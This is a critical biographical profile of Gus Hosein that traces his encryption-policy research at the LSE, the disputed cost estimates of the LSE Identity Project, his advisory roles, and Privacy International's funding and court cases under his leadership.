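# Gus Hosein: from technology policy research at the LSE to leading Privacy International

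## How did research on encryption bring Hosein to Privacy International?

Gus Hosein has been executive director of Privacy International (PI), a London charity that researches, campaigns and litigates on surveillance and the use of personal data, since 2012. PI began in 1990 under Simon Davies. Hosein came to PI from academia. PI's page about him, *Gus Hosein*, lists an honours degree in mathematics from the University of Waterloo in Canada and a doctorate from the University of London. His doctorate, at the London School of Economics (LSE), dealt with encryption (scrambling information so that only someone with the right key can read it) and two governments' efforts to control it. Most of his academic papers from those years are under the name Ian Hosein.

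In his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Regulating the Technological Actor*, Hosein recalls skipping an algebra lecture at Waterloo in November 1992 and then failing to follow the next one, on cryptography, which he had looked forward to all term. Five months later, the new Clinton administration announced an encryption policy for the American public, and cryptography became politically contentious. Hosein wrote an undergraduate paper on the policy in 1994. He took this interest to the LSE's Department of Information Systems, where researchers study computing together with the organisations and societies that use it.

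### Why governments wanted the keys

Julius Caesar's cipher replaced each letter with the one three places along, so its key was the number three. Modern keys are very large numbers, measured in bits. A 56-bit key is one of 2^56 possibilities. Anyone without the key can try them all, which cryptographers call brute force, and every added bit doubles the work.

For most of history, two people who wanted to encrypt a conversation had to share a key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this. Two people openly agree on two numbers, x and n. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when x^a is divided by n. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder when x^b is divided by n. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and divides by n, and both get the same remainder as x^(ab) would give. An eavesdropper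 sees both messages but cannot feasibly compute the shared result if n is large enough. The pair can use that result as the key to one conversation and then destroy it.

Strong encryption helped shops and banks that were moving onto the internet, but it also hindered anyone tapping a line. Police with a warrant could still intercept an encrypted call, but they couldn't understand it. Janet Reno, the US Attorney General, argued in 1996 that the government wanted only to keep the power it already had. Officials preferred key escrow, in which a copy of the key is kept where the state can obtain it.

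Eleven cryptographers and security specialists argued in response that key recovery would weaken the security it was meant to preserve. Hosein treats their report on its risks as a turning point. They warned that keys that should be deleted after a call would have to be stored, leaving them exposed to thieves and corrupt staff. The system would also have to manage billions of keys and serve more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and nobody had experience building anything like it.

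In Britain, the same argument arose from online commerce. In 1997 the Conservative government proposed compulsory licences for "trusted third parties", firms that would provide encryption services and vouch for people's identities online. To get a licence, a firm would have to keep copies of its customers' decryption keys. The consultation drew more than 260 responses, including one from Hosein, who also submitted his as a master's-level essay.

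The same year, he and some LSE colleagues joined with PI to organise Scrambling for Safety, a conference on the British plans. He writes that he was then leaning towards the pro-regulation side and had not made up his mind about the dangers the two governments described. The conference introduced him to campaigners, and through them to the cryptographers who advised them. It also gave him access to closed mailing lists and early word of new proposals. He also had to teach the subject to master's students and, as he puts it, hold his own in conversation. By his account, his opinion changed as he learned the technical detail, among people who were mostly on one side. By the time he was interviewing software companies for the thesis, he had an email address at privacy.org.

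### The technological actor

In his thesis, Hosein compares American and British encryption policy. The American case runs from the Clipper chip of 1993, a telephone chip with built-in key escrow, to the relaxation of export controls on encryption in 1999 and 2000. The British case runs from the first licensing proposals in 1996 to the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (the RIP Act). Hosein sorts the policies by what they do to the technology. A government can ban encryption, interfere with the design of the algorithms, secure access to the keys, or keep keys short enough for its computers to guess.

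He gathered as many accounts as possible of what the participants thought they were doing. He collected over 4,500 documents, read the parliamentary debates on the RIP Bill, followed the mailing lists for years, and interviewed staff at Microsoft, Entrust Technologies and Lotus for a total of eleven hours. He then picked out "moments of interest", when people disagreed about what a technology could do or when a system failed.

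The theory owes most to Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science who included things as well as people in his explanations of social change. Hosein's "technological actor" is a technology whose own properties help shape what policy can achieve, though he does not mean that machines have intentions. He rejects the view that the mathematics of encryption made control hopeless from the start. That view makes it hard to explain why governments fought over control for a decade, or why companies built weakened products to satisfy them. He also rejects the view that a device simply carries out the wishes of whoever ordered it, which cannot explain devices that defeat their makers' purposes.

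The Clipper chip is the clearest illustration. AT&T was developing a secure telephone that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved cipher with 56-bit keys, and officials worried about who would buy it. In April 1993 the White House offered Clipper as an alternative, with a stronger cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency. Its 80-bit keys allowed about 16.8 million times as many possibilities as DES, but copies of the keys would be held in escrow.

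With each transmission the chip sent a block of 128 bits, the law enforcement access field:

- 80 bits held the key to that conversation, encrypted under another key unique to the chip
- 32 bits identified the chip
- 16 bits were a checksum, a short number by which the receiving chip could tell that the block was valid

A third key, shared by the whole family of chips, encrypted the entire block. Police with a warrant would decrypt the block with this family key, read the chip's number, and ask the escrow agencies for their parts of that chip's own key. With that key, they could recover the key to the conversation. To stop people from leaving out the block, the designers made the receiving chip decrypt nothing until it received a valid one.

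In 1994 Matt Blaze, an engineer at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found the weak point while examining a related chip for computer data. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, few enough for a computer to search. Software could therefore produce a block that passed the test but was useless to the police, while the NSA's cipher still fully protected the conversation.

The flaw was hard to fix because the three parts already filled the 128 bits, and doubling the checksum to 32 bits would take 16 more. A longer block would have required re-engineering much of the system, and wireless telephone companies had warned that the block had to stay small. Alternatively, the designers could send only 64 bits of the conversation key and leave the police to guess the rest each time, which Blaze thought would take a few seconds. According to Steven Levy's history of the period, which Hosein cites,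 the NSA had wanted a larger checksum and the FBI had insisted on all 80 bits of the key. Their disagreement over a few bits led to a weakness in the policy that no White House statement could fix.

It is unclear how much the hole in Clipper mattered, since Clipper was unpopular anyway. A petition against it gathered 50,000 signatures, and by one account only about 9,000 Clipper telephones were ever sold, mostly to the FBI. A later thesis held at Royal Holloway, *What caused the Clinton administration to discontinue its efforts*, gives the decisive role to industry, which argued that key escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. It ranks free encryption software and constitutional challenges as much less important. This conflicts less with Hosein's account than one might expect, because he says that he describes the conditions in which policy changed and does not offer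 an authoritative explanation of why it did. His claim is easier to defend but harder to test as a result, since it identifies what historians should include without settling how much weight to give it.

The dispute over key length makes a stronger case for him. In 1997 the heads of American law enforcement and intelligence told Congress that even 56-bit keys were too hard for them to break. William Crowell of the NSA testified that 78,000 computers had needed 96 days to break a single DES message, and that a 64-bit key would have taken 7,000 years. In fact, eight extra bits multiply the work by 256, so it would have taken about 67 years. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine for $210,000 that could search for a DES key in about four and a half days, and published the design. Until then, officials had been able to dispute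 experts' estimates of what such a machine would cost, which was hard to do once one had been built.

### The campaign against the RIP Bill

Before coming to power in Britain in 1997, Labour called controls on encryption "wrong in principle, unworkable in practice" in its manifesto, though it wanted a power to demand decryption under judicial warrant. The new government made the licences voluntary, then abandoned escrow in 1999. It instead sought the power to compel people to surrender their keys, which it included in the RIP Bill in February 2000, alongside new rules on interception.

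As first drafted, the bill let the authorities serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believed to hold a key. Anyone who failed to comply could be imprisoned for two years, and a person who had lost the key had to prove it. Telling others about a secret notice could lead to five years in prison.

Hosein opposed the bill in several roles at once. He worked with PI, sat on the advisory council of the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a think tank that briefed members of both Houses, and worked with Davies and others on a report for the British Chambers of Commerce. *Doing Politics Around Electronic Commerce* (Whitley and Hosein, 2001), which he wrote with his LSE colleague Edgar Whitley, looks back on how that report worked. Some of the people who wrote the report had meant to publish it under PI's name. Using the Chambers' name let them make points that ministers and newspapers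 would not normally have listened to.

The report's main claim, which most newspapers led with, was that the bill would cost the British economy £46 billion over five years. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, put the figure down to "a fevered imagination and some very poor arithmetic". He had a point. The report's itemised costs for interception, such as security-cleared staff, secure rooms and a protected network to a government centre, came to between £13 million and £27.5 million a year, less than a third of one per cent of the five-year total. The rest was an estimate of lost trade, servers moved abroad and engineers' time diverted from better uses.

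Whitley and Hosein are more interested in how the itemised costs changed the debate. They use Latour's model of politics, in which deciding which people and things deserve consideration comes before deciding how to accommodate them. The bill's drafters had overlooked the cleared staff and the secure rooms. Once the report had put a price on them, Parliament had to discuss them, and the government eventually agreed to bear a larger share of internet providers' costs and to set up a technical advisory board. They also apply the model to their own side's report, conceding that it counted only business costs, left out civil liberties and human trafficking, and so risked the same short cut for which they faulted the government's experts.

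In the House of Lords, ministers rewrote much of the section on keys. Demands would now normally be for the readable text, and only exceptionally for the key. People could choose which key to hand over, so they could disclose one conversation without exposing all the others. If a defendant raised a real doubt about whether they still had a key, the prosecution had to prove that they did. Hosein notes that ministers justified these changes, including those that protected defendants, mostly as responses to industry. By a single vote, peers rejected a requirement that the Secretary of State approve each demand for a key. The bill became law on 28 July 2000.

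The technology limited the law here too. A person served with a secret notice could not reveal it, but could cancel the key and issue a new one, as users of encryption routinely do. The old key would then be useless for reading future messages. Forbidding this would have damaged the online commerce that Parliament wanted to encourage. Hosein and Whitley returned to the bill in a 2002 journal article, *The regulation of electronic commerce*, using its passage to identify problems that other countries might face in writing such laws.

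### Studying one's own campaign

Hosein's thesis is a campaigner's history of his own campaign, and he openly addresses the objection this invites. He says that he was neither passive nor neutral, that he cannot suspend his prejudices, and that his understanding may owe more to the policy's opponents than to its supporters. He also discloses that Microsoft and IBM helped to fund the research. In his defence, he points out that he began on the other side of the question and that taking part gave him access a detached observer would have lacked. He sought testimony and policy papers from supporters of the controls, checked participants' accounts against one another, and used only material that was public or attributable. People who had lived through the events then read his account.

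The public sources are the best part of this answer because a sceptical reader can check Hansard or the consultation papers. The reviewers are a weaker safeguard because David Banisar, who read the American chapter, had worked for civil society groups throughout that dispute, and the people with whom Hosein discussed the British findings sat on FIPR's advisory council. Hosein is only guessing when he predicts that government officials, who were on the other side, would find his account simplistic but fair.

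Hosein's two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. In his thesis, he argues that his presence did not distort what he was studying, because his own actions had no notable effect on the debate. Two years earlier, Whitley and Hosein wrote that the Chambers of Commerce report, which Hosein worked on, "played a major role" in the debate.

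## What did Hosein's policy research and advisory work contribute?

Less than five years after the RIP Act, Hosein, Whitley and Davies again estimated the cost of a government bill, this time for national identity cards, and ministers again ridiculed the result. This work, the LSE Identity Project, is the best documented piece of Hosein's policy research, although his share is nearly impossible to separate from his colleagues'.

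### The identity card plan

In November 2004, Tony Blair's government published a bill to reintroduce identity cards to Britain, which had abandoned its wartime card in 1952. The larger part of the plan was the National Identity Register, a central database that would hold more than fifty categories of information on each person, including biometrics (body measurements such as fingerprints) and a log of activity on the person's entry. To stop people from registering twice, the system would compare each new applicant's biometrics with those of everybody already enrolled. As the register grew, so would the number of comparisons and the scope for false matches.

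Ministers wanted the system for national security, crime, immigration control, illegal working and public services. Nobody would have to carry a card, but ministers could, with Parliament's approval, order people to register. Anyone who missed an appointment for a biometric scan could be fined up to £2,500 each time.

The LSE began its project in January 2005 and published its main report, *The Identity Project* (LSE, 2005), that June. Its credits list Davies and Hosein as "project mentors" and Whitley as research coordinator. According to an LSE (2005) library record, all three co-ordinated the reports, 16 professors oversaw them and about 60 researchers contributed. The team also consulted panels of 85 people from 43 organisations, and asked them to assume that the bill would pass and not to debate whether identity cards were right in principle.

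The team accepted the government's aims and called the idea of a national identity system supportable, but objected to this design. Identity systems in other countries worked best when they had clear, focused purposes, while the British one had many. The register could become a target for attack, and parts of the bill appeared to conflict with data protection law and the right to privacy. Nobody had used biometrics on such a scale, and the Home Office later conceded to MPs that there had been no independent tests of iris scanning on databases of millions.

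The team published an alternative design without the central register or the government's record of each use of the card. Richard Thomas, who oversaw data protection as Information Commissioner, welcomed it in a preface.

### The cost estimates

The government expected the scheme to cost £5.5 billion over ten years. The LSE team put it at between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion, made up as follows:

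| Ten-year cost (£ million) | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing identity cards | 814 | 1,015 | 1,216 |
| Passports | 3,936 | 3,936 | 4,065 |
| Card readers for the public sector | 291 | 306 | 317 |
| National Identity Register | 1,559 | 2,169 | 2,910 |
| Managing the register | 2,261 | 3,658 | 5,341 |
| Staff | 1,719 | 3,368 | 5,308 |
| Miscellaneous | 22 | 64 | 117 |
| Total | 10,602 | 14,516 | 19,274 |

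Two lines, staff and managing the register, account for about three-quarters of the gap between the low and high totals. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about running the system, and much less about making cards or buying readers. The passport line is based on the Passport Service's own figures. Without it, the low total would still be £6.7 billion, though the team noted some confusion over how the government's figure related to the cost of biometric passports.

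The two sides were also measuring different things. By 2006 the Home Office was quoting an average running cost of £584 million a year. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Identity Card Technologies* (2006), recorded the LSE's explanation that its figures had always included set-up costs and the cost of integration with other departments. The claim about integration is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, which states that the estimate excludes public and private sector integration costs.

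Ministers particularly disputed the assumption that people would have to renew their documents every four to five years, which the LSE's *On double counting costs for an ID system* defended. The government expected cards to last ten years. When the accountants KPMG audited the government's figures in 2005, they called a card's durability over ten years "questionable" and recommended revising the estimates. This supported the LSE's doubts about how long cards would last, but not its total cost estimate. According to the Home Office, KPMG also found that most of the assumptions it examined were based on appropriate benchmarks.

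The committee declined to guess the true cost, but said it was "incredulous" that the Home Office could be so sure of its running costs when it did not yet know what the technology would cost. The breakdown officials had given the committee in confidence contained no figures.

### The attack on the report

The dispute began before the report was published, when newspapers reported in late May 2005 that the LSE's analysis pointed to a cost of £300 per person. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, called the costings "simply mad" on the radio on 16 June, while acknowledging that his officials had not seen the report. The £300 figure came from an early draft, and The Register (2005) pointed out that it never appeared in the published version. The Independent calculated a minimum of £170 a card from the published range, compared with the Home Office's figure of £93.

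Davies, Whitley and Hosein (2011), in *How academic research makes impact*, give their own account of what followed. The LSE moved the launch to 27 June, the day before MPs debated the bill, so that its director, Howard Davies, could introduce the report. Clarke then called the work "technically incompetent" and Simon Davies "partisan". Howard Davies complained in a letter to *The Times* of "bullying and intimidation" by the Home Office, whose most senior civil servant had telephoned him. In January 2006 Blair told the Commons that the report was "actually written by the leading campaigner against ID cards".

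The credits suggest that Blair was wrong about who wrote the report. But the question about independence was reasonable, and it applied to Hosein as much as to Simon Davies, since both worked for Privacy International. The credits give no affiliation for either man, although they link other contributors to campaign groups such as Liberty and Statewatch. The involvement of the 16 professors partly addresses the concern, as does the cost table, which a hostile reader could check line by line.

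The Home Office responded in writing in July, on the costs and the alternative design. In its August reply, the LSE (2005) complained that officials had passed over 80 per cent of the relevant text on even those two subjects, but it accepted a few criticisms of the alternative design. The Home Office also said that the LSE had allowed between £500 million and £1 billion for marketing, and the minister Andy Burnham repeated the higher figure to Labour MPs in February 2006. The LSE team's briefing *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear* (2006) replied that there was no such item. The table supports this, since its miscellaneous line never exceeds £117 million.

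Critics had better grounds for attacking the team's technical knowledge, because its interim report of March 2005 had confused the iris with the retina. John Daugman, the Cambridge scientist who developed and patented iris recognition, told the committee that the work was "unscientific", as Claire Sanders reported in *Times Higher Education*. The LSE team said it had taken specialist advice and made many corrections before the main report. The committee's chair had criticised Daugman for not declaring a commercial interest. Daugman denied having one, as he had transferred his interest in the patents to a charitable trust in 2004.

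The House of Commons committee thought the reports had usefully opened up debate, but that the early errors and the emphasis on cost had then held back a wider discussion. It also criticised the Home Office for trying to undermine the report's credibility and motivation instead of producing a dispassionate critique.

### How much credit the report deserves

The bill became law in March 2006, but the report probably helped to change it. The Act required the government to report to Parliament on the scheme's costs every six months, which the committee attributed to the row over cost. By the LSE's own account, its estimates had fuelled that row in the House of Lords. But its researchers complained that the version then before the Commons would let the Home Office leave out other departments' costs.

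After the 2010 election, the new Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition used its first Home Office bill to repeal the identity card scheme. The government's notice *ID cards consigned to history* (2010) put spending on the cards and other biometric work at £292 million, and savings in planned investment at £835 million. Officials then shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes holding the details of 15,000 people, according to *ID card database destroyed*.

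*Costly, problematic proposals for identity cards scrapped*, a case study the LSE wrote to demonstrate the impact of its research, makes the largest claim, that the research persuaded the government not to spend up to £20 billion. That figure is roughly the top of the LSE's own range of estimates and includes about £4 billion for passports, which Britain still issues. The case study has better evidence that the research influenced the argument over identity cards, such as more than 200 explicit mentions of the LSE reports in 56 days of parliamentary debate. It also quotes David Blunkett, a former Labour Home Secretary, as saying that the report had changed attitudes to the scheme.

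The scheme might have been scrapped even without the report. The Liberal Democrats had long opposed it, and by 2010 almost every party except Labour had promised to scrap it. The scheme had also run into repeated trouble, with revised plans in 2006 and 2008. A fair reading is that the LSE team gave opponents arguments and figures that they used heavily, and that an election then brought the scheme to an end.

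### What the authors took from it

Whitley and Hosein returned to the affair in their book *Global Challenges for Identity Policies* (2009), which moves from a survey of national systems to the British scheme, and then to "short-circuiting debate" and "intentional ambiguity about technology". They focus mainly on how Parliament reached its decision. They argue that ministers treated the technology as a settled matter for experts, separate from politics, yet left it so vague that nobody could test their claims about it. This extends the pair's earlier argument about short cuts, which they had made over the RIP Bill.

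For example, the Act did not specify which biometrics the scheme would use, so Parliament approved the system without deciding one of its most contentious features. The Commons committee was concerned to find that the Home Office had chosen face, iris and fingerprints before it had finished gathering evidence.

Hosein still distrusts the Home Office. At a London event for the report's twentieth anniversary in 2025, he said that a government that really wanted identity infrastructure to help people "wouldn't let the Home Office within a 100 miles". Biometric Update's *LSE Identity Project reflects on 20 years* also reports that he wants a system that nobody fears to join and nobody wants to be outside. His argument is still about design and trust, as it was in 2005, and it leaves room for some kind of identity system.

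### Policy laundering

Ministers had also defended the cards by saying that international obligations required biometrics, but the LSE team found no evidence for this. Hosein (2004) had written on the same subject separately in *The sources of laws*, which describes several ways governments make policy outside national debate. One, named after money laundering, is policy laundering, in which a government gets an unpopular policy agreed internationally and then adopts it at home as an obligation.

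He applied the idea to identity cards the following year in Eurozine's *Walking on the dark side*. The essay first appeared in an issue of the magazine *Index on Censorship* that he guest-edited, according to Eurozine's *Big Brother goes global*. By his account, British officials first pushed for biometric standards at the EU and the UN. The government then told the public that the United States, the EU and international standards were forcing it to collect everyone's fingerprints, iris scans and facial images. But the passport standard, from the UN's civil aviation agency, did not require fingerprints, and no international rule called for a vast database of them.

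This example fits the definition less well than it first appears to. A laundered policy should return to the country as a real international obligation, but by Hosein's own account the standard fell short of what ministers wanted and they overstated it. Overstatement is easier to expose, since anyone who obtains the standard can check it. The essay also cites no document showing that Britain had pushed for the standards, the claim that most needs such evidence.

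Hosein concedes that international agreement has also spread data protection and human rights law. He objects to negotiations that shut out legislatures, campaigners and journalists. This objection is about procedure, so it would also apply to policies he likes.

The point about passports may have had a more traceable effect than the £19.2 billion figure. According to Davies and colleagues, the Liberal Democrats listened to the finding that Britain had no obligation to put fingerprints in passports, and promised to scrap the plan. According to the LSE's case study, the proposal to scrap it came out of the party's discussions with the research team about saving money, and the coalition adopted it. Scrapping identity cards already had wide support, so the researchers plausibly made more difference on passports. However, only the researchers and their university give this account.

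Hosein had also opposed US-VISIT, a program introduced under George W. Bush that fingerprinted foreign visitors at the American border. In an interview with Plutopia, he recalled that Privacy International was "the only organization on the planet" to oppose it. He objected to fingerprinting children and to keeping the data, by his account, for 100 years. Brazil retaliated by fingerprinting American visitors, and Hosein enjoyed the irony when Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, objected to a practice his own government had begun.

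The claim to have been alone is based on Hosein's memory, and in the same interview he says the EU was "very much on our side". He doesn't mention the campaign changing the programme, and Japan introduced an equivalent. In Britain, KPMG advised the identity card team to consult US-VISIT about the costs of biometric matching.

### Advisory posts

Hosein's advisory work is much harder to assess, because the public record is mostly job titles. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made him a visiting scholar and an adviser to its Technology and Liberty Project. The publisher's biography for Whitley and Hosein's book lists his subject there as international technology and liberty issues. Two ACLU staff, Barry Steinhardt and Jay Stanley, are listed among the Identity Project's contributors, and Steinhardt wrote for the magazine issue that Hosein edited. These links show collaboration, but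 what Hosein advised the ACLU to do is undocumented.

According to the same biography, he had recently advised UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, and the UN Special Rapporteur on terrorism and human rights, an independent expert who reports to the UN. Later profiles describe him as an external evaluator for UNHCR. They do not identify the programme he evaluated, his findings, the agency's response or which of the rapporteur's reports he worked on.

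Hosein co-authored a report with the International Committee of the Red Cross on the humanitarian use of data, according to a World Bank profile. He also wrote a post for the Red Cross's blog called "Protecting the digital beneficiary". There is no record of whether either changed how aid agencies collect data.

Hosein also sat on an advisory board for the digital identity portfolio of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. Privacy International lists this among his past board positions but does not give dates or describe his advice. He has been on the advisory board of the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet, since October 2023. There is no published account of his contribution there either.

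### The contact tracing board

An organisation can advertise its advisers without following their advice, so critics who accept advisory posts risk giving it credibility. The Covid-19 contact tracing app is one test of this concern, because some of the advice became public.

In March 2020, NHSX, the health service's digital unit, invited Hosein onto the ethics advisory board for an app that would warn people who had been near someone infected. *Bringing ethics into governance* (Samuel and Lucivero, 2021) describes the board's role as giving timely advice and recommendations on ethical issues while developers worked at speed. The app's first version relied on users to report their own symptoms, without a confirming test.

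On 24 April the board's chair wrote to Matt Hancock, the health secretary. In *Key principles for an ethical and effective CV19 contact tracing app*, Montgomery (2020) acknowledged that lockdown was damaging personal freedom and mental health. But he warned that self-reported symptoms would produce false alarms, and that an unreliable app could give people a false sense of security and increase the spread of the virus. The board wanted testing built into the app "as soon as reasonably possible", and openness with the public.

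Three days later, Digital Health's *NHSX sets up ethics advisory board to oversee contact-tracing app* (2020) reported the board's creation and quoted NHSX's chief executive as saying that NHSX had "prioritised security and privacy" at every stage. The letter stayed private until May, so for some weeks the public knew that the app had an ethics board but not that the board had serious doubts about the app. By the time the letter became public, the trial on the Isle of Wight had begun, as Digital Health's *Unreliable contact tracing apps could provide false sense of security* (2020) noted.

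This supports the worry, at least for those weeks. But the board's advice was critical and eventually became public, so this does not show that the board was a sham. In June the government delayed the app's launch. Kind and Parker (2020) welcomed that decision in *Turn it off and on again*, but nothing establishes that the board's warning caused it. In August the Ethics Advisory Group (2020) drafted a report on its work, which covered its formal and informal advice and reflected on transparency. Dido Harding, who ran the test and trace programme that the app was meant to serve, wrote the preface.

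Hosein's part is undocumented. The letter was written on the board's behalf under its chair's name, so it does not show whether he pressed for the warning or for earlier publication. A right for the board to publish its advice immediately would have removed much of the difficulty, because NHSX could not then have announced the advisers without their doubts also being public.

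## How has Privacy International changed under Hosein?

Hosein had been running Privacy International for more than seven years when he joined the contact tracing board in March 2020. A speaker biography on the Barcelona Centre of Contemporary Culture's website, updated on 15 May 2012, still describes him as deputy director. The accounts for the year to January 2013 list him as executive director. These sources show roughly when he took over from Simon Davies but give no reason for Davies's departure.

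PI, a company since January 2002, registered as a charity at about the same time, on 26 May 2012, according to its annual report (Privacy International, 2022). In England a registered charity must publish its accounts and answer to trustees, who are usually unpaid. It can campaign to change the law in support of its charitable purposes, but it cannot back a political party.

PI's trustees meet up to five times a year. They set its strategy and Hosein's pay, and leave the daily running to him. PI recruits new trustees through open applications. Four joined on 1 February 2021, after two had resigned during 2020 (Privacy International, 2021). The board at that time also included Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the ACLU, which Hosein had advised.

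### Has the charity grown?

PI's income appears to have grown by 22 per cent in four years, from £1.98 million in the year to January 2021 to £2.42 million in the year to January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. But PI changed its accounting between those years, and the Commission's register still shows the old figure for 2021.

Under the old method, PI counted a multi-year grant as income as soon as it had the signed agreement, which made its income look erratic. It reported £4.2 million for the year to January 2020 and less than half that for the following year, although its spending fell only from £1.96 million to £1.85 million. Under the new method, PI counts money in the year for which it is due. Applying this method to the 2021 accounts added £1.12 million that PI had counted earlier and moved £157,000 into later years, raising income for the year to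 January 2021 to £2.95 million. The table uses the reworked figures for that year.

| Year to 31 January | Income | Spending | Grants to partner groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £2.95m | £1.86m | £346,000 |
| 2022 | £2.28m | £1.90m | £232,000 |
| 2023 | £2.02m | £2.10m | £235,000 |
| 2024 | £2.59m | £2.07m | £100,000 |
| 2025 | £2.42m | £2.12m | £198,000 |

Income therefore fell by 18 per cent over the period, before adjusting for inflation. NGO Explorer's *Privacy International*, a page of charity data, adjusts PI's finances using CPIH, an official measure of consumer prices that includes housing costs. CPIH rose by about 22 per cent between 2020 and 2024, so even the income figures on the register show no growth in real terms. Measured from the reworked figure, income fell by about a third in real terms.

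That comparison overstates the decline in income, because emergency and project grants during the pandemic had raised the first year's total. Measured from the following year, income fell by about a tenth after inflation. Spending, a steadier guide to the charity's size, rose by 14 per cent in cash terms but fell by about 6 per cent after inflation. PI employed an average of 23 people in the year to January 2020, 25 the next year and 26 the year after. On this evidence, it has stayed about the same size in recent years.

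### Who pays for it

Almost all of PI's money comes from grants. In the year to January 2022 its funders were the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Paul Hamlyn Foundation and the Swedish government's aid agency, Sida. PI refuses money from corporations, which it says would endanger its independence.

The largest single grant entry that year was £540,541, nearly a quarter of all income, and the four largest together made up 79 per cent. Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, supplied £487,370, about a fifth of income. Privacy International spends much of its time suing governments, but it was not suing Sweden's in any of its best-known cases.

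PI's trustees recognised the danger of relying on so few donors and wanted to raise more from the public, whose donations were then below 1 per cent of income. Three years later donations and legacies were still only £27,970, or 1.2 per cent. PI earned slightly more than that from its investments.

Two of the most useful grants also had end dates. Ford's five years of general support began in October 2020, and Sida's support for PI's strategy ran to January 2025. The accounts end that month, so they cannot show whether PI replaced the grants.

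If PI lost a big funder, it could draw on its reserves for a while. In January 2022 it held £623,000 in general funds, which it described as five months of operating costs; its target was six. At that year's rate of spending, the money would have lasted about four months, so PI presumably left some project costs out of its calculation. The trustees had also set aside nearly £1.6 million for planned work over the next two years.

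Grants can also shape what a charity works on. The Open Society Foundations funded PI from November 2018 to January 2021 to challenge what was driving the spread of digital identity systems. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation gave it three years' funding from February 2021 to investigate the use of data in immigration. Hosein had worked on both subjects since his LSE years, but the accounts don't show whether he or the funders proposed the projects.

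Luminate's funding is more awkward because Hosein was also an adviser to the Omidyar Network, of which Luminate is an offshoot. The Omidyar Network began helping PI to build up its organisation in mid-2013, and Luminate took over that support in 2019. Hosein's advisory role is undated and may have overlapped with this funding. PI could show whether it did by publishing the dates.

### Research, complaints and partners

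Staff are Privacy International's main expense and accounted for two-thirds of its spending in the year to January 2022. Its *Financial and Annual Reporting* divides the 2021 budget into 75 per cent for campaigns, advocacy and research, 13 per cent for management and 12 per cent for direct support to partners. It gives no separate share for litigation.

PI's work on police searches of mobile phones combined a regulatory complaint with lobbying. PI complained to the UK's privacy regulator about the way police forces were copying the contents of people's phones. The regulator investigated and published a report. The government responded with new rules in its policing bill of 2021, and PI then lobbied for amendments. PI says only that it "contributed" to several of them, which is probably accurate, since many groups lobby on a bill of that size.

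Other complaints also go through official bodies. One led the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, to open an inquiry into the European Commission's transfers of surveillance capabilities. PI also joined two groups representing gig-economy workers, Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers and Couriers Union, in a campaign against how companies monitor and manage drivers. Their open letter gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and Uber invited the three groups to a meeting.

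Privacy International reported 728 media appearances in 2021, up 44 per cent on the year before. The figure is a measure of the charity's visibility but weak evidence of its effect on policy. In the same report, PI explains why it stayed out of the arguments over Covid passports and vaccine mandates. It writes that it could have "fomented outrage and gained followings", but chose to work on the World Health Organization's technical standards, which it expected to outlast the pandemic. This choice is consistent with Hosein's earlier writing on policy laundering.

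Abroad, PI funds national organisations that know the local law and politics. Over the two years to January 2022, they included Unwanted Witness in Uganda, Fundación Karisma in Colombia, ELSAM in Indonesia and the Foundation for Media Alternatives in the Philippines. Most grants in the second year were under £20,000. PI leaves some recipients unnamed because their work is sensitive.

PI's work with groups outside Britain has shrunk, and less money now reaches them. Grants to partners fell from 19 per cent of spending in the year to January 2021 to 9 per cent in the year to January 2025, with a low of 5 per cent in between. The pandemic also kept PI's staff at home, and spending on travel and accommodation fell from £79,869 in the year to January 2020 to £528 two years later. The trustees called the resulting inertia hard to shift. The grant figures do not cover the work that PI's staff do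 directly with partners.

### Going to court

In its campaign over the RIP Bill, PI relied on a more influential name. It does not need one in litigation, because once a court accepts a case, the government has to respond to the claimant's arguments and the court has to address them.

Litigation is also cheap for PI, given the work involved. Legal and professional fees came to £32,955 in the year to January 2022, less than 2 per cent of spending. Salaried lawyers do part of the work under a legal director, Caroline Wilson Palow. Barristers at Blackstone Chambers, Brick Court Chambers and Garden Court Chambers have given their expertise, as have firms such as Linklaters and students at university law clinics. Hosein is responsible to the trustees for the whole programme and has to find the money for the staff. But the lawyers make the legal arguments, and public sources don't show which cases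 he personally chose.

Credit is even harder to assign when PI works with other groups. In 2021, for example, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had breached the rights to privacy and free expression. PI says it "supported and led many aspects" of that eight-year case, which it fought alongside Liberty, Big Brother Watch and others. The ruling was only a partial defeat for the governments concerned, because the court also accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has adequate safeguards.

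### Can the courts review the surveillance tribunal?

PI's best-known case in Britain concerned a clause in the RIP Act, the law Hosein had campaigned against nineteen years earlier. The Act set up the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies and can sit in secret. Under the clause, the tribunal's decisions, including those about its own jurisdiction, could not be "questioned in any court".

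In 2014 PI had complained to the tribunal about hacking by GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency. The tribunal ruled in February 2016 that a minister could authorise hacking with a warrant that described a broad class of equipment without identifying each target. PI thought this was a mistake of law and asked the High Court to review the ruling. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both held that the clause prevented them from reviewing it.

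The Supreme Court disagreed in May 2019, by four votes to three. Lord Carnwath, who gave the leading judgment, applied an old principle that a decision resting on a legal error is not a valid decision, so a clause protecting "decisions" does not protect it. If Parliament wants to prevent High Court review, it has to use much clearer words. Lord Sumption, dissenting, replied that the tribunal was itself a judicial body, created to review the agencies' conduct, and that Parliament was entitled to make the tribunal's decisions final.

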